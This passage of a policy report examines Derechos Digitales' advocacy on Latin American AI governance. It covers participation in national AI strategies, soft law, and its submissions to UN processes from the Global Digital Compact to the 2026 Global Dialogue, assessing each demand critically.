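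Their position paper cites UNESCO's Recommendation, the OECD's principles and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. Only the convention, which comes from Europe, is a binding treaty. Countries outside Europe can join it, and Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations. These organisations evidently did not see a text's Northern origin as a reason to leave it out.

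The summits are not known to have produced a treaty, regulator or complaints procedure. Ministers cannot create enforceable rights by signing a declaration, because their parliaments would have to pass laws or ratify a treaty.

### Participation in national AI strategies

The Santiago governments wanted AI policy that reflected the region's needs, but a text written in the region can still leave out many of the people who live there. In *Inteligencia Artificial y participación en América Latina*, a study for Derechos Digitales, Hernández, Canales and de Souza (2022) tested this by examining how Brazil, Chile and Uruguay drew up their national AI strategies and how Colombia drew up its ethical framework. They chose these countries because each had finished and published its document.

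The researchers drew up a grid of six criteria:

- how accessible and open the process was
- what information the government gave
- how diverse the participants were
- how well the consultation worked
- whether the public had real influence
- whether people could trace what happened to their comments

Participants in each country filled in the grid, and the researchers added information from official documents. They also sorted the comments by sender and asked participants whether the final text reflected their views.

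All four governments had made some effort to consult, mostly by accepting comments online or by email, but the study found no effective inclusion of historically marginalised groups or people with disabilities. Contributors also could not find out whether officials had accepted their comments into the final text, or why not. A scale that the study borrows from earlier research classes this level of participation as "consultation", in which people may express their concerns, but others make the decisions and do not guarantee to use what they said.

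Derechos Digitales had itself encountered the problem in Chile. In *Consideraciones críticas sobre el borrador de la Política Nacional de IA Chile*, it praised the government for inviting comments but complained that the format left no room to analyze the draft as a whole.

The study relied on only a few informants, and its acknowledgements include one of the organisation's own staff for Chile and a former official of Uruguay's digital government agency. People whose proposals a government rejected may also judge the process more harshly than those whose proposals it accepted. But LACNIC's *De la Red a los algoritmos*, a separate study of AI governance in the region, similarly found that governments and businesses dominate these processes, that consultations lack traceability and that civil society and marginalised groups have a limited role.

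Late consultation and comments that disappear are therefore problems in national processes as well as international forums. Hernández and colleagues recommended involving people from the design stage, offering offline ways to comment and explaining what became of each contribution. A government could follow these recommendations regardless of where its draft originated.

### Soft law as a first step

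There is a reasonable case for starting with soft law. UNESCO's members agreed on the Recommendation about two years after asking for it, while a treaty among so many states could have taken far longer and might have covered less. A government with few AI specialists can use a readiness assessment to find out which laws it lacks. Principles are also easier to revise than statutes when the technology changes.

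Chile is the best example of soft law leading to government action. It was one of the first countries to complete a readiness assessment, and in May 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. UNESCO presented both as following its recommendations. But the bill's risk levels are modelled on the EU's AI Act, so it is hard to say how much UNESCO contributed.

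Derechos Digitales accepts soft law as a complement to human rights obligations, but Canales told Brazil's Senate in *Democracy and fundamental rights* that principles were not enough. UNESCO seems to agree. Before the Santiago summit, La Región Hoy reported UNESCO's view that governments urgently needed AI frameworks that went beyond voluntary commitments.

Events since 2021 mostly support the organisation's view. Al Sur reported in April 2023 that facial recognition was still spreading through the region's public spaces with few safeguards, well over a year after the region's governments endorsed a text against mass surveillance. The IDB's *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* cites a 2025 regional index that found "mucho plan y poca acción" (a lot of planning and little action). Some of this inaction is due to a lack of money and skilled staff, which a binding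 law would not fix by itself.

It is unclear whether soft law delays binding rules by making governments appear active. Nobody has shown that Latin American countries would have legislated faster without UNESCO, and Brazil's bill stalled for other reasons. The Santiago Declaration specified neither the next legal step nor a date for it, though a declaration is most likely to help when it includes both.

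In April 2026, Derechos Digitales asked for international criteria to check whether AI products comply with human rights, so that countries could hold providers accountable (*Intervention at UNESCO on AI Governance*). Such criteria would be soft law at first, but a national regulator could write them into a licence, or a ministry buying software could write them into a contract.

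## UN consultations, from the Global Digital Compact to the 2026 Global Dialogue

Between 2023 and 2026, Derechos Digitales made its argument in several UN consultations on AI, both alone and in coalitions. It began with the preparations for the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024.

### Requests for the Compact

In its April 2023 submission, Al Sur asked that the impact assessments described above reflect conditions in each region and cover economic, social, cultural and environmental rights. Assessors would also check whether a system could widen existing inequalities. A welfare system can handle personal data lawfully and still turn away the people who need it most, so an assessment limited to privacy would miss that harm.

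Al Sur also wanted suppliers to disclose who was involved in a system, how they developed it, what data it uses and what risks or abuses they had found. Researchers could not get much of this information about Chile's child-risk scores. Al Sur asked for offline ways to take part in decisions, and for UN bodies to follow the same rules when they set standards for AI, pay for it or use it.

A month later, on 25 May, Michel Roberto de Souza spoke for Derechos Digitales alone at a UN session on AI. de Souza (2023), in *Global Digital Compact Deep Dive*, made five requests of the Compact:

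- build on existing UN work, including the High Commissioner for Human Rights' call for a moratorium or ban on some AI tools
- stress that states must respect human rights throughout an AI system's life
- reinforce technology companies' responsibility to do the same
- include human rights impact assessments and due diligence
- give civil society a part in all international, regional and national discussions

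The first request combines the High Commissioner's 2021 proposals for a permanent ban on AI that cannot comply with human rights law and a moratorium on high-risk AI until adequate safeguards existed. The moratorium covered facial recognition in public spaces, so the High Commissioner had left open the possibility of allowing it later.

### What governments adopted

In the Compact's section on AI, governments commit to promoting scientific understanding of AI, making different countries' rules more compatible and helping developing countries build capacity. They also commit to promoting transparency, accountability and human oversight "in compliance with international law", according to *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, a summary by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. To carry out these commitments, they agreed to create a scientific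 panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

| Request in 2023 | What governments agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with skills and local industry | To build capacity, especially in developing countries | Taken up |
| Transparency from suppliers | To promote transparency in general, with no list of what suppliers must publish | Weakened |
| Participation, including offline | To hold a Global Dialogue that includes non-governmental groups, with no mention of offline options | Weakened |
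| Impact assessments before use | Nothing in the AI section; elsewhere they call on companies to carry them out | Weakened |
| A moratorium or ban | Nothing | Absent |
| The same duties for UN bodies | Nothing in the AI section | Absent |

Even where the Compact matches a request from Derechos Digitales or Al Sur, there is no evidence that either group influenced the text. Many governments and other campaigners also wanted transparency and help for developing countries.

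Other groups were also disappointed. Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* reports complaints that the text grew vaguer as governments sought consensus, and that its objectives had too little basis in human rights law. Two days before the summit that adopted the Compact, the campaign organisation ETC Group complained in *Corporate Capture of the UN Summit of the Future* (2024) that the text no longer dealt effectively with the environmental dangers of digital technology.

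The request for bans had more success in the General Assembly. In a resolution of March 2024, six months before the Compact, the Assembly called on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. But the resolution is not binding either, and each government can decide which systems the resolution covers.

### Advice to the UN's expert group

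While governments negotiated the Compact, Derechos Digitales also advised an expert group that the UN Secretary-General had asked to propose ways of governing AI worldwide. In written comments of 29 March 2024, Derechos Digitales (2024) rejected the idea of "AI for good" and asked the group to delete a box of beneficial uses from its interim report. It pointed out that even an error rate below 1 per cent can be harmful when a government uses a system at huge scale. An error rate of 1 per cent in a programme the size of Brazil's Emergency Aid would affect almost 680,000 people.

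That is a good reason to examine claimed benefits closely, but not to leave them out. Automation also made Emergency Aid fast, and a government deciding whether to automate a service needs to know that.

In its comments, Derechos Digitales also criticised interoperability, the effort to make countries' AI rules compatible. It feared that countries would settle on weak common rules and lose the freedom to choose their own. It wanted trade agreements to leave each country free to restrict a product, tax technology companies or apply competition law. It similarly warned that a single global template for human rights impact assessments could leave out the concerns of local communities.

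This defence of national sovereignty is awkward for an organisation that distrusts many Latin American governments, because a country free to adopt stricter rules can also adopt weaker ones. Derechos Digitales answers that human rights law sets a minimum everywhere, and it asked for global criteria to check whether AI products meet that minimum. Such criteria would also be a common standard, so the organisation's objection is specifically to common rules that stop countries from adopting stricter ones.

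On 21 May 2024 the expert group held a consultation on Latin America and the Caribbean, where Jamila Venturini spoke for Derechos Digitales (2024). She asked the group to remove any suggestion of trade-offs between fundamental rights. Instead she recommended the inter-American human rights system's test, which requires a restriction on a right to have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. This still involves balancing, but a government has to justify the restriction first. Police who want facial recognition in a station, for instance, would have to show that a less intrusive measure would not work.

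Venturini also said that several of the region's most worrying AI systems, including facial recognition in public spaces and predictive welfare systems, had come from international cooperation. She wanted impact assessments before development banks or other funders supported such systems. She also wanted a global body to oversee international institutions, including UN agencies, and said that spending on AI should not divert money from more basic programmes.

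The group's final report, published in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. None of its seven recommendations was for a body to supervise development banks.

### Cultural rights

In November 2025 Derechos Digitales and APC, an international network of civil society groups, jointly answered questions from a UN expert body on the right to development. Their submission, *EMRTD study on "Artificial Intelligence, Cultural Rights and the Right to Development"*, is more positive about AI than Derechos Digitales' 2024 comments. It describes how AI could help people document endangered languages and virtually reconstruct dispersed museum collections. For example, if native speakers record their language, AI can generate new audio for younger generations to learn from.

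These benefits depend on who controls the material. The two organisations complain that AI developers take local cultural work as training data and rarely reinvest in the communities that made it. They want those communities to have rights over their work and a say in how others use it. This extends Derechos Digitales' argument about the supply chain, which had mostly been about labour, minerals and personal data.

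The submission is less convincing when it calls human creativity "irreproducible by AI". Many artists worry because AI can produce work that competes with theirs. The argument for seeking their consent does not depend on whether a machine can be creative.

### The first Global Dialogue

The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel in August 2025. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries.

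Derechos Digitales had spent months trying to influence the meeting's format and agenda. In March Lara Castro asked the UN to consider venues outside New York, because United States immigration policy could keep people away. She also pointed to calls to pause data centre construction until companies disclose their effects on the environment and human rights. In April Derechos Digitales asked for transparent criteria for choosing speakers and for a civil society representative to assist the co-chairs.

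In May the organisation joined 24 others in a submission by the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), whose members come from the Global North and South. The coalition wanted the Dialogue to recommend "red lines", meaning uses of AI that governments should prohibit. It also asked for at least half of the speaking time to go to non-governmental participants.

The coalition was more open to common standards on two points than Derechos Digitales had been alone. It made interoperability a priority, though it said countries need not adopt uniform rules. It also praised HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU. Two years earlier, Derechos Digitales had wanted references to legal interoperability removed and had warned against standard assessments.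 The difference may reflect compromise among the coalition's 25 organisations more than a change of mind.

Venturini spoke for Derechos Digitales in Geneva about manipulative design and AI's environmental footprint. On manipulative design, Derechos Digitales' *Intervention* (2026) cites 2023 data that 99 per cent of the people shown in sexual deepfakes are women. It also cites a study by one of the organisation's team members, who looked at more than 100 apps on Google's Play Store and found that almost 70 per cent used nude or sexually suggestive images of women in their promotional material. The study is evidence of how developers market the apps, but not of how often people use them for abuse. Venturini concluded that teaching users to be careful is not enough when companies profit from manipulative design.

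She asked for mandatory transparency, assessments throughout a system's life and limits on the circulation of systems whose providers "cannot prove they are safe for all types of users". Read literally, the last demand would keep almost any general-purpose product off the market, since few are safe for everyone. Medicines regulators also put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but they approve drugs with known side effects when the benefits are large enough. The demand would be more workable if it applied to particular uses and set an acceptable level of risk.

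Venturini asked for binding environmental rules that would require companies to disclose their water and energy use and the harm their supply chains cause. She suggested building on the Escazú Agreement, a Latin American and Caribbean treaty on environmental information, participation and justice. Escazú has no rules specific to AI, but it is a good model for the organisation's purposes because it comes from the region and binds the countries that have ratified it.

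She also argued that "more AI or better AI can't resolve the impacts created by AI". This goes too far, because a more efficient model uses less energy per task, although total consumption can still rise if people use it more.

### After Geneva

Five civil society coalitions, including the Global Digital Rights Coalition, published a joint account of the meeting later in July. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) welcomes the Dialogue as a start but finds that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that governments and other participants had few chances to engage directly with each other. The coalitions asked for help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

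Civil society groups wanted the co-chairs to name specific red lines, including biometric mass surveillance, some forms of social scoring and AI that meaningfully increases the threat from biological or nuclear weapons. The last of these shows that their agenda extended beyond present harms.

Several of the report's sentences on the environment closely match Venturini's speech. They may come from a draft the coalitions shared, but they suggest that Derechos Digitales helped shape what civil society asked for. They do not show that it influenced governments.

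The co-chairs' summary lists broad themes such as capacity, human rights, child protection and international cooperation. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, which makes Lara Castro's concern about access to the United States more pressing.

### How the demands changed

Derechos Digitales asked for impact assessments, bans and a role for civil society throughout this period, but its focus shifted. In 2023 it mostly discussed how Latin American governments used AI, especially in welfare and surveillance. By 2026 it was paying more attention to companies, from app developers to data centre owners. This makes the UN more relevant to its work, because a national regulator can supervise a welfare ministry but has little power over a supply chain that crosses several continents.

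The organisation had also become more specific about how to put principles into practice. Three weeks after the Dialogue, *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) proposed a permanent international mechanism for documenting harm from AI. Communities, journalists, trade unions and researchers would collect evidence to shared standards, and UN bodies would assess it. The scientific panel would continue its work, but local groups could report a problem before scientists reached a consensus on it.

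The proposal would fill a gap, because a regulator in Paraguay may not know that the same product has already caused harm in Brazil. The organisation had suggested a simpler version in its March 2024 comments, in which the UN would tell countries when another country had judged a system unsuitable. Either version would need a way to check reports and let suppliers respond, or companies could dismiss the whole record because of a few false accusations. Venturini and Meira call for shared methods but do not explain who would settle such disputes.

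### Other Latin American positions

TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights organisation and fellow member of Al Sur, makes a very similar argument. In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, Sequera Buzarquis writes that imported frameworks assume mature institutions that Paraguay and many other countries lack. She wants rules on risk to fit local conditions and opposes importing the EU's AI Act unchanged, but she also wants countries to share incident reports and agree on common safety thresholds. Her article is not fully independent support for Derechos Digitales' position, because it relies partly on research by Lucía Camacho of Derechos Digitales.

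Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), the position paper that Latin American and Caribbean groups prepared around the Santo Domingo summit, instead calls for a binding international instrument, with a monitoring body and regular reports from governments. It also urges countries to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Derechos Digitales is not among the 18 organisations that endorsed the paper, though IPANDETEC, another member of Al Sur, is.

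The signatories are more enthusiastic about AI than Derechos Digitales. They want governments to treat AI as strategic public infrastructure and invest in shared computing power for the region. Derechos Digitales told the UN's expert group that helping countries adopt AI was not the job of international cooperation. The disagreement matters because a region that does not build its own capacity may stay dependent on the foreign companies that both groups criticise. But new data centres would use more water and energy, and governments could use the extra computing power for surveillance.

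The Council of Europe's convention creates binding duties based on human rights, which Derechos Digitales says it wants. Its contents give more reason for caution than its European origin. Governments have some choice over how to apply the convention to private companies, and they do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. A Latin American government could therefore ratify it and still keep some of its most sensitive surveillance outside it. Derechos Digitales opposed blanket exemptions for national security in March 2024.

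### The limits of UN texts

Derechos Digitales criticises ethical principles because nobody can enforce them, and the same is true of the Compact and the Dialogue. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) notes that the Dialogue is not a regulator and has no mandate to make binding rules. Derechos Digitales asked for action on bans in 2023 and was still asking in 2026, two years after the General Assembly accepted the principle. Preparing for these meetings also takes time that a small organisation could spend on Brazil's AI bill.

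The organisation takes part anyway because it values the UN as a truly global forum and argues that the UN can help countries trace environmental damage and labour abuses abroad. And the UN's human rights bodies already receive evidence and question governments about treaties they have ratified. Venturini and Meira want these bodies to have more money and stronger mandates to deal with AI. The bodies' recommendations would still not be enforceable like court judgments, but they would rest on legally binding duties.

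These are good reasons to use the UN for problems that cross borders, but they are weaker for problems inside a country. Colombia's own court and oversight bodies, for instance, created its duties on government AI.

Funding is one area where a non-binding UN text could have an effect fairly quickly. A development bank can require an impact assessment before it lends for a facial recognition system, without waiting for a treaty or a new law. UN agencies could adopt the same rule for the AI they buy. Al Sur asked for this in 2023 and Venturini repeated the request in 2024, but it was not among her main demands in Geneva.
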